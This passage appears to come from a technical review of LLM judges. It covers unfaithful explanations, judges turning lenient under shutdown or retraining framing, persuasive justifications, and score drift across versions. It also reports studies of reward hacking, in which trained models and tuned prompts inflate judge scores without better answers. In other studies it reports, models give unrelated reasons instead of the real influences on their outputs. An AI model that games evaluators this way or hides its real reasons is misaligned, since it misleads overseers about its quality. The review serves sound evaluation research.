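Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the reasons changed when the verdict stayed the same. They report a distance of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, which they read as substantial rewriting. This is weaker evidence, because two differently worded texts can give the same reason. These distances are also surprisingly high, because under the paper's formula the two texts' numerical representations would have to point in largely opposite directions, which is unusual for two explanations of the same choice.

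Judges changed fewer verdicts after the label correction when they first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing the notes. The share of changed verdicts fell to between 5% and 22%, whereas merely asking judges to reason through the criteria left it at 76% to 82%. With fixed notes, the judges called most pairs a tie, which was reasonable because two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The test doesn't show whether this procedure would still find a real difference in quality. It also covered only summaries, and the study reports no confidence intervals.

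Larger and closed models have the same problem. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges pairs of factual answers or short stories with invented labels about the author or date. They measured how much more often a judge chose a response when it carried one label instead of the other, and how often the reason mentioned the label. These are some of their results:

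| Judge | Invented label | Texts | Shift in choices (percentage points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

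GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date label in their reasons, even though it strongly affected their choices. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind, also found that judges' reasons never mentioned the labels. But Qwen3-235B often mentioned the date when judging factual answers. It also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although that label barely changed its choices. Whether a judge mentions a label therefore doesn't show whether the label affected its choice.

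### Judges that know the stakes

An evaluation prompt might tell the judge what its scores are for. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether this changes the scores. They had three judge models label 1,520 responses, ranging from safe to openly harmful, as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every response under four system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a task. One prompt was neutral. Each of the other three added one consequence: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users. This produced 18,240 judgments.

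The judges tended to become more lenient. The largest shift on the study's two safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On one of them, the share of subtly harmful responses it labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. This happened with the message about release to millions of users, which the researchers had expected to make judges stricter. Some falls were larger on the third benchmark, a set of general questions, with a fall of 12.5 points for DeepSeek-V3 on 80 responses and 30 points for DeepSeek-R1 on only 10.

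The average effect was much smaller. The paper reports that the share of responses labelled unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on the two safety benchmarks, but the falls in its detailed tables average only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and message in the tables for these two benchmarks, the share fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. DeepSeek-R1 also ran with some randomness, so part of its shift may be noise.

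DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these reasoning texts, all from runs with an added message, for words such as "retrain", "shut down" and "consequence", and found none. They conclude that people can't detect this bias by reading a judge's reasoning.

That conclusion is probably right in practice, but the zero is somewhat suspect. The search list included ordinary words such as "production", which could easily come up in a discussion of dangerous chemicals, so a faulty search might also explain it. Most verdicts also didn't change, and in those cases there may have been no influence to report. The other two judges produced no reasoning texts to search.

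An evaluator can detect the bias without relying on the judge's reasoning by scoring the same diagnoses with and without the message. Leaving the stakes out of the prompt is even simpler.

### An audit that found good explanations

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, reached a more favourable result. They tested 37 models as judges on 534 labelled items, most of them about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful or otherwise undesirable, and read a subset of the explanations from three judges. Up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ 32B were high quality, compared with 80% to 86% for the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. The smaller model's weak explanations were often too general or didn't fit its verdict.

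Biskupski and Kleber also report that better explanations accompanied more accurate verdicts, so reading a sample of reasons is useful for finding a judge that has misunderstood its task. But they didn't change the inputs to test whether the verdicts depended on the stated reasons. The 98% therefore doesn't contradict the label experiments, because a judge could write an excellent explanation for a verdict that a label had influenced.

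The tasks were also fairly easy, since the best judge reached an F1 of 0.96. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used harder pairs of answers, in which one answer contained a planted error. When a judge picked the right answer, another model checked whether its reason identified the error. The share of reasons that did ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These estimates are rough (the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%), and the checking model sometimes rejected good reasons, so the true shares may be higher. Still, a judge can evidently reach the right verdict and give an irrelevant reason for it.

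### Looking right and being the cause

Chehbouni and colleagues use the term face validity, from measurement theory in the social sciences, for measurements that look plausible. The 98% figure is evidence of face validity. In the earlier studies they discuss, researchers checked whether judges' explanations were coherent or stable, but not whether they were faithful.

Evaluators need different tests to check whether a judge's stated reason is accurate and whether it caused the score. Suppose a judge gives a diagnosis a 2 and explains that it "cites no log line for the memory leak". A reader can confirm that the log line is missing. To find out whether the omission caused the low score, the evaluator has to add a valid log line and run the judge again. The missing line probably mattered if the score rises to 4, but if it stays at 2, something else is keeping it down. The evaluator should also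 try adding an irrelevant line of the same length, in case the judge rewards longer text.

A judge's written reason can also be faithful but bad. If a judge prefers an answer because its author is educated, and writes this down, the stated reason is accurate, but the author's education should not have influenced the judgment.

Asking another model whether an explanation is correct may not help much. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this on explanations of why a system had denied a request. Each of three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but the ratings barely tracked how faithful the explanations were. Given one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, a judge would rate the faithful one higher only about 55% of the time, where 50% is chance. One judge did far better on the more concrete question of whether changing the facts named in the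 explanation would get the request approved. The researchers could verify this only because they could compute the answer exactly.

### When someone disputes a score

Suppose an agent blames a failure on a memory leak, and the judge gives its explanation a low score because "the evidence does not support a leak". The agent's developer objects, and the evaluator cites the judge's reason to defend the score. If the judge had no telemetry, that reason is another generated claim about the failure that nobody has checked. A specific reason isn't much reassurance, since one judge wrote specific reasons while giving nearly every item the same score.

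The evaluator could ask the judge to explain itself further, but *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that its answer may be misleading. The researchers asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into each model's reasoning that told it to leave out an obvious choice. The models included that item more than 99% of the time before the insertion and only 7% to 44% of the time after it, so reasoning text can affect an answer.

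The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. When the inserted sentence gave an extreme motive, such as hatred of humans, the models acknowledged it in only 1% to 18% of cases. They usually offered an unrelated reason, such as wanting to represent more fields. When the motive was milder, one model acknowledged it 71% of the time, but the other two only 14% and 35%. These models weren't acting as judges, and an inserted sentence is an unusual influence, but the follow-up question resembles asking a judge why it gave a score of 2.

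Relying on a second judge is no safer. When Biskupski and Kleber had models review and correct their own verdicts and explanations, accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt. To settle the dispute, someone has to check the telemetry, either by reading it or by applying rules whose result anyone can recompute.

### What an audit record needs

If the evaluator keeps a complete record of how the judge produced a score, others can at least rerun the judge and test what affects its score. Standards for such records are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) includes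 tracking results among the steps of an automated evaluation. For a judged diagnosis, a usable record would contain at least the following:

| Item | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version | The exact model version and settings such as temperature, or a copy of the weights if they are open | A product name can refer to different models over time |
| Prompt | The full text, including the system prompt and rubric | One added sentence can shift verdicts |
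| Inputs | The diagnosis, reference answer, trajectory and any labels, in the order the judge received them | Irrelevant labels can affect the choice |
| Raw output | The complete reply, and the program that extracted the score | The extraction step can introduce errors |
| Repeat runs | Every score from several runs on the same input | A disputed score may be a chance result |

The judge's raw output is easy to overlook. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a program searched the judge's reply for the words "safe" and "unsafe", then for variants of them, then for a numerical score. If it found none of these, it sent the reply to GPT-4o-mini for classification. Without the original reply, nobody could tell whether a stored verdict came from the judge or from GPT-4o-mini.

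When Biskupski and Kleber ran their 12 best judges five times at temperature 0, agreement between runs was at least 95.54% for every judge and prompt. But a judge that consistently follows an irrelevant label would also produce high agreement. The evaluator can check for this influence by using the record to rerun the judge with only the label removed. If the judge is a hosted model that the company has since withdrawn, the evaluator can't rerun it and can only see from the record what the judge received and returned.

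## How weak explanations earn high scores

An explanation can score higher without containing a better diagnosis. The text may happen to suit a bias in the judge. A developer may try many prompts and keep the one whose outputs score highest. Or the developer may train the agent's model with the score as the reward, so the model learns to produce more of what the judge accepts.

### Plausible explanations of wrong answers

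One way to test for accidental bias is to keep an answer fixed and change only its explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on 14 judges that read images as well as text. Each judge received an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, along with a question about it and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. The judge then rated the proposed answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the 180 proposed answers, of which 96 were wrong.

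The judges saw each answer alone and with several kinds of explanation. On average, they accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 70.3% when they saw a plain justification of 80 to 100 words. The step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written with its answer had about the same effect (71.4%). So did arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and flattery (70.1%), so an ordinary justification was about as misleading as deliberate persuasion.

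The effect varied widely between judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: alone | Wrong answers accepted: with plain justification | Correct answers accepted: alone | Correct answers accepted: with plain justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% | 32.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 61.5% | 77.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 72.9% | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33.3% | 72.9% | 39.3% | 76.2% |
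| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.3% | 89.6% | 81.0% | 95.2% |
| Mean of all 14 | 57.6% | 70.3% | 76.7% | 87.4% |

The eight open-weight judges accepted about 20 percentage points more wrong answers on average. Four of the six closed models also accepted more, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer.

Most judges also accepted more correct answers, which suggests that explanations made them more lenient in general. Cai and colleagues tested this with two quantities from signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no decisions:

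d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A higher d′ means the judge separates right answers from wrong ones better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. For InternVL3.5-8B, plain justifications lowered c from −0.54 to −1.46 and d′ from 0.67 to 0.41. Across all 14 judges, c fell by 0.39 on average, but d′ didn't clearly change.

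This leniency can raise an agent's pass rate even when its answers stay the same. At the average rates in the table, an agent that is right half the time would pass 67% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The judges also accepted more correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and an evaluator who tracks only accuracy could miss the problem.

Two control conditions suggest that the content of the explanation matters. The judges accepted 54.5% of wrong answers when the explanation was generic filler that could accompany any answer, slightly fewer than with no explanation. They accepted only 25.5% when the explanation came from a different question. The judges evidently responded to whether the text supported the answer, but often failed to check the text against the image.

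Being able to answer a question correctly only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations of wrong answers. The researchers also paired 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations raised their acceptance of the wrong answers from about 16% to 23%.

The format of the judgment mattered too. Explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the judges used numerical scales or reasoned before their verdict, and by 0.20 to 0.23 when the answer and explanation formed a single passage. The last result may be the most relevant, because agents often write a diagnosis as a single passage.

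The experiment used images rather than telemetry, and the researchers set the judges' reasoning to the lowest available level. The task was also hard for these judges, which classified only 58.3% of answers correctly even without explanations. In a related result, *Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) found that changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false positive rates.

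### Restating the source or finding nothing

An explanation can also score well because it says too little to be wrong. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the interpretations, and people rated 60 of them.

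One interviewee's remark began "So we're talking about a PD that", where PD means professional development. A model interpreted this to mean that the interviewee was discussing professional development. The judge gave the interpretation 5 out of 5 for correctness and called it an accurate summary, while the human raters gave it an average of 2.44. In another case, a model interpreted "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" as astonishment. The human raters gave this interpretation 4.89, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added something the speaker hadn't explicitly stated.

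A judge with the same habits might reward a diagnosis that repeats the alert ("the proxy's error rate passed its threshold") and give a lower score to one that infers a cause from several log lines. Han and colleagues chose their examples because the judge and the people disagreed strongly on them, so the examples don't show how common this kind of error is. Their judge's coherence score was even less informative, since 59 of the 60 interpretations got the maximum.

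Another way to avoid a specific mistake is to report that the data are missing. DataRobot's own report, *Judging judges*, describes this problem in systems that search documents and then answer questions. When a system failed to find the figures it needed, it explained fluently that they weren't available, and the judge gave it full credit. The company says this flaw skewed its results by 10 to 20%, but the report doesn't include the calculation.

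In one of its examples, the judge accepted the claim that there was too little information, even though the reference answer listed several names from a family tree. So a reference answer doesn't always prevent this error. An agent that investigates failures could similarly get credit for writing that the telemetry is inconclusive when it hasn't looked at the right log.

### Self-preference

Self-preference, also called self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to score its own model's outputs higher than equally good outputs from other models. Zheng and colleagues reported it in their 2023 paper on LLM judges. A judge may also score its own model's outputs higher because they are better, so to show bias the evaluator has to compare texts that people rated as equally good, or check whether the judge's errors favour its own model.

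A result from failure diagnosis may look like evidence against this bias, but it concerns something else. Oin (2026), in *LogDx-CI*, used logs from 35 real failures of automated software builds and tests. One model summarized each log, and another read the summary and diagnosed the failure. A fixed program scored the diagnosis, so no judge model was involved. The study tested whether a diagnosing model does better with summaries from its own vendor:

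| Diagnosing model | Score with Claude Haiku's summaries | Score with gpt-5-mini's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.583 | 0.654 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.608 | 0.652 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with search tools | 0.690 | 0.749 |

Oin reports that pairs from different vendors won in three of the four rows, by 0.071 on average. The table shows that they won in only two, the first and the last, with an average advantage of 0.017 across all four rows. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote the better summaries in three rows, but one of those is the row where it also made the diagnosis. With 35 cases, the averages could easily move by 0.05. The results show no consistent advantage for same-vendor pairs, and they don't test whether a judge favours its own vendor's explanations.

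### Choosing prompts by their scores

Developers can raise a score by trying several prompts and keeping the best one, but some of the gain is luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good prompts, each on a different set of 50 cases, and the judge passes half of the explanations on average. The best prompt will typically score about 63% by chance. Testing it on new cases removes this gain. But a prompt that won because it suits the judge's bias will keep its advantage as long as the same judge scores the new cases.

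*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of search. Four models answered questions from Swiss law exams, and over six rounds each model revised its own prompt in response to a judge's scores. On 2,541 new questions, the final prompts raised the same judge's scores by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100.

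The researchers then scored the answers with a different judge from the one used in tuning. Prompts tuned with the lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, raised scores from the stricter judge, DeepSeek-V3, by 3.5 to 12.1 points, while prompts tuned with DeepSeek-V3 raised Qwen3-32B's scores by only 1.0 to 5.8 points. Some of the DeepSeek-tuned prompts contained narrow instructions about particular legal provisions, which suggests that they were fitted too closely to the tuning questions.

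A score gain that carries over to a second judge is some evidence of better answers, but the two judges may share a bias. Distinguishing real improvement from shared bias would require experts to grade the answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt tuner that raised a model's score without improving the content of its rationales. The judge compared the rationales with reference rationales and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The tuner changed the prompt so that every rationale began with standard text full of those keywords.

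Developers can also overfit the judge's own prompt. In the same study, a judge whose prompt was tuned on 15 directories of code matched human labels exactly 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. Developers should therefore report a judge's accuracy on labelled cases that they did not use to write its prompt.

### Training against the judge

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each one and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. If the reward is a judge's score, training pushes the model towards whatever the judge scores highly. This push is called optimization pressure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score as a sum:

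judge score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers everything the judge wrongly rewards, such as length or self-praise. Noise averages out over many examples, but bias doesn't. If quality and bias vary independently and by the same amount among a model's answers, and noise is small, then choosing the highest-scoring answers raises bias as much as quality. Reward hacking occurs when bias keeps raising the score while true quality stays the same or falls.

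Researchers knew about this problem before LLM judges became common. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts that Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in 2022 as an increase in an imperfect reward that lowers the true objective. In a 2023 paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. They found that training against such a model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for the true objective.

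Rubrics don't prevent this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. A judge marked each criterion in a question's rubric as met or unmet, and the weighted score was the model's reward. A panel of three stronger judges scored the same answers, but their scores weren't used in training.

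With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose steeply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met at each checkpoint. On medical questions, the share of these that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

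The judge wrongly credited criteria in three ways, about equally often: it accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied claim as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. All three errors could easily occur when a judge scores diagnoses. For example, a rubric might require the agent to name both the faulty service and the change that broke it, and a judge might give full credit to an answer that names only the service.

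Using a stronger judge did not fix another problem, which came from the rubrics themselves. On medical questions, the panel of judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

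The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized errors or padding. A rubric for diagnoses that awards points for a timeline, a mechanism and cited evidence, but deducts none for false claims, would have the same weakness. The study is limited mainly because the panel also consists of language models and the researchers ran each training set-up only once.

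*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that checked accuracy against exact answers instead of using a panel. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model to favour the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's scores weren't inflated.

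Accuracy was low because the answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 8.6 points. High accuracy limits the gap, which by definition can't exceed the share of wrong answers.

### A revision loop with no clear judge-specific gain

Milder optimization may do less harm. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), a study mainly about replacing judges, tested this on 40 machine learning research proposals. A judge commented on each proposal, a model from a different family revised it, and the cycle repeated for six rounds. As a control, 20 proposals also went through generic revision without the judge's feedback.

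The revised proposals scored 0.30 standard deviations higher when the judge scored them again with new random seeds (95% interval 0.10 to 0.53). To test whether the judge's feedback had produced a judge-specific gain, judges from another family scored proposals revised with that feedback and proposals revised generically. Those revised with feedback scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher (interval −0.17 to 0.30). Zhang and Yang conclude that judge-specific gains of 0.26 or more are unlikely, but gains of 0.10 to 0.25 remain possible.

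This comparison is weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. A gain that only the original judge rewards wouldn't appear in other judges' scores, so the result mainly puts an upper limit on how much extra the feedback raised those scores.

The researchers also limit their claim to the conditions they tested, in which the judge kept no memory between rounds, the revisions were mild, and the loop stopped after six rounds. Training a model's weights applies far more pressure, so the result doesn't conflict with those of Mahmoud and colleagues or Zhou. It suggests that a few rounds of editing with a judge's comments don't necessarily produce a large false gain.

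### Which remedies have measured effects

Using a judge from another model family, a common precaution, helped little in Zhou's experiment. After training, the original Qwen judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, and a Gemma judge that was not used in training accepted 92%. A Llama judge accepted only 57%, but it also accepted only about 65% of correct answers, so it barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Even when all three judges had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed. DataRobot likewise found that a majority vote of three or five models agreed with human labels no better than a single judge did.

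When merely prompted to recompute the answer, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. A judge that answers independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself.

This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the mathematics problems, but a judge without telemetry can't diagnose an incident independently. Even a judge with telemetry would reject correct diagnoses whenever its own diagnosis was wrong.

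Short warnings in the prompt are cheaper to run but less reliable. Cai and colleagues tested five, and two helped most. Telling the judge to be conservative raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average. This instruction helped one judge by 22.7 percentage points but made another slightly worse. Telling the judge to determine its own answer first raised rejection by 13%. That effect may have been small because the judge could output only its verdict, not its own answer.

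The case for length control is weaker. Earlier research reports verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of content, and the answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment grew much longer during training. But the wrong answers that Zhou's judge misjudged became shorter, and plain justifications of at most 100 words misled most of Cai and colleagues' judges. A length limit could reduce padding, but it wouldn't stop a short, plausible explanation from raising the score of a wrong diagnosis.

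Hiding the rubric could stop developers from writing prompts to match it, but it isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model without showing it the rubrics, and it still learned to meet their criteria from the rewards alone. A related method, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. *RubricArmor* says this is meant to keep the model from optimizing the same rubric twice.

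A small number of known answers can help more. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations became more accurate at first, but with much longer training its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the training prompts prevented the collapse. In root cause analysis, planted faults could supply these answers.

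## How scores change when the judge changes

Judge drift is a change in scores that comes from the judge or its prompt while the scored outputs stay the same. If an agent's average score falls from 3.8 to 3.5 between March and June, the agent may have become worse, but someone may also have edited the judge's prompt or switched to a newer judge model. To recognise drift, an evaluator first needs to know how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

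### Noise from run to run

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Most pairs were more stable, with a median of 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but on 28% of the pairs more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority.

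Disagreement was likely in this test because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and left the temperature at its default of 1. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so some changed verdicts may reflect position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

Judges usually score diagnoses one at a time, and these scores also vary. In the same study, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85, so a one-point gap between two diagnoses could easily be noise.

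At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable next word, so identical inputs should produce identical replies. But a server processes many requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how it rounds numbers. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes this as a likely cause of the remaining noise but does not test it.

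Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on the same inputs, with fixed model versions, temperature 0 and a fixed answer order, and measured how often two runs gave different verdicts. This gives higher figures than Yagubyan's measure, the share of verdicts that go against the majority. If a judge prefers one answer in eight runs out of ten, 20% of its verdicts go against the majority, but 16 of the 45 pairs of runs (36%) disagree. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 chat prompts, pairs of runs disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another set of prompts, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.71%. Because the rate varies so much between judges, evaluators have to measure it for the judge they use.

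Much of this noise averages out. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models, the same three models made up the top three in all ten runs, and the same five made up the top five. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that add most to measured inconsistency often matter least for working out a ranking.

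Repeating the judge call makes the verdict on a single item more stable, but the gains shrink quickly. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three runs, and reaching 95% took eleven. On the less stable half of the pairs, reaching 90% took fifteen runs.

### Edited prompts

Developers often reword a judge's prompt to make it clearer, without meaning to change the standard, but the scores can change anyway. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, by Yuchen Zhu, reports an extreme case in which ChatGPT scored the same eight saved outputs under three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0.0 out of 10 with the first version, 8.0 with the second and 10.0 with the third. The judge found that all eight outputs broke the required format under the first prompt and that none did under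 the other two.

Eight outputs can show that a large effect is possible, but not how common it is. Yagubyan tested a milder change, using two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases, though some of these differences may be noise. Zhu advises treating a prompt edit like a software migration, with a small trial first and criteria for undoing it, and never combining scores from different versions of the judge prompt.

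### Newer agents

A judge can also become less accurate when the agents it scores change, even if the judge itself doesn't. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used solutions from older, weaker models to train judges to compare two solutions to a maths problem, one right and one wrong. They then tested each judge on new problems, with solutions from either the older models or newer, stronger ones. A judge scored a point only if it chose the right solution both when it came first and when it came second.

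Singh and colleagues trained nine judges by applying three training methods to each of three models. All nine were less accurate on solutions from newer models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer solutions instead were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them. The drops were smaller on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, ranging from 0.1 to 1.8 points.

Old training data can't be the whole explanation, because the same three models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the maths problems when they had no judge training. The two sets of solutions answered the same problems, so the stronger models' solutions were probably harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes were less obvious. This matters for diagnoses, where the judge is usually a general model with a prompt. An evaluator who checked a judge against human labels on last year's agent needs new labels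 when a stronger agent replaces it.

### Whether a newer judge is a better one

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges on four datasets with human labels. Four judges were Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other four were successive releases of the MiniMax model, from M2 to M2.7. On three datasets, the judge chose the better of two answers. On the fourth, it gave a grade on a three-level scale.

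The researchers ran 18 tests comparing each judge with the next on the three datasets of paired answers. After correcting for multiple tests, they found only two clear gains, both between the judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, and also rose on a sample from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before it, and the differences never exceeded 2.2 points. A gain of that size would be hard to detect with LLMBar's 419 pairs, so there may still have been small improvements.

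Even the largest Qwen model wasn't better everywhere:

| Dataset | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (tricky pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (user preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM (general tasks) | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three grades) | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The declines in the last two rows are within the margin of error, but these rows show no sign of the improvement one might expect from a model almost twenty times larger. More accurate judges were less biased, but still showed some bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen model and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7.

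Asking the same judge several times improved accuracy only slightly, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. On LLMBar, the majority vote of five answers from Qwen3-1.7B was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single answer.

Two judges with the same accuracy can be wrong about different items. If a team uses scores to decide which diagnoses to accept, upgrading the judge may therefore change many of those decisions even if accuracy stays the same.

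### Three ways a version change can alter scores

Zhang and Yang studied how scores change with the judge by having different judges score the same items. They used 348 research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions, along with human reviewers' scores and lists of confirmed flaws. Three pairs of open-weight judges, each an older and a newer version from the same family, scored the proposals with the same prompt. The researchers kept exact copies of the weights so that each version stayed the same. They set aside 48 proposals, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, as anchors, a fixed set for comparing versions.

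Zhang and Yang write a judge's score as

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z stands for the judge's ratings of an item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, and w · z is the weighted total. The offset b raises or lowers every total by the same amount. The function g turns the total into the printed score. Higher totals get higher scores, but g may rise steeply or be almost flat.

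Nobody can read these quantities out of the network. The formula is useful because each kind of change leaves a different pattern in the scores. Suppose a judge rates proposal A 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B 5 for soundness and 8 for novelty:

| Judge | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, with equal weights | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Shifted scale: b rises by 1 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
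| Changed order: soundness now counts for 80% | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Lost resolution: g is almost flat, and scores are whole numbers | 7 | 7 |

A real version change can combine these effects, and each of the three pairs did so to some degree. The table below gives the average shift in standard deviations (SD) of the scores:

| Version change | Shift on the anchors | Shift on other proposals | Share of the top 30% replaced | Main effect |
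|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | Shifted scale |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% | Changed order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | Lost resolution |

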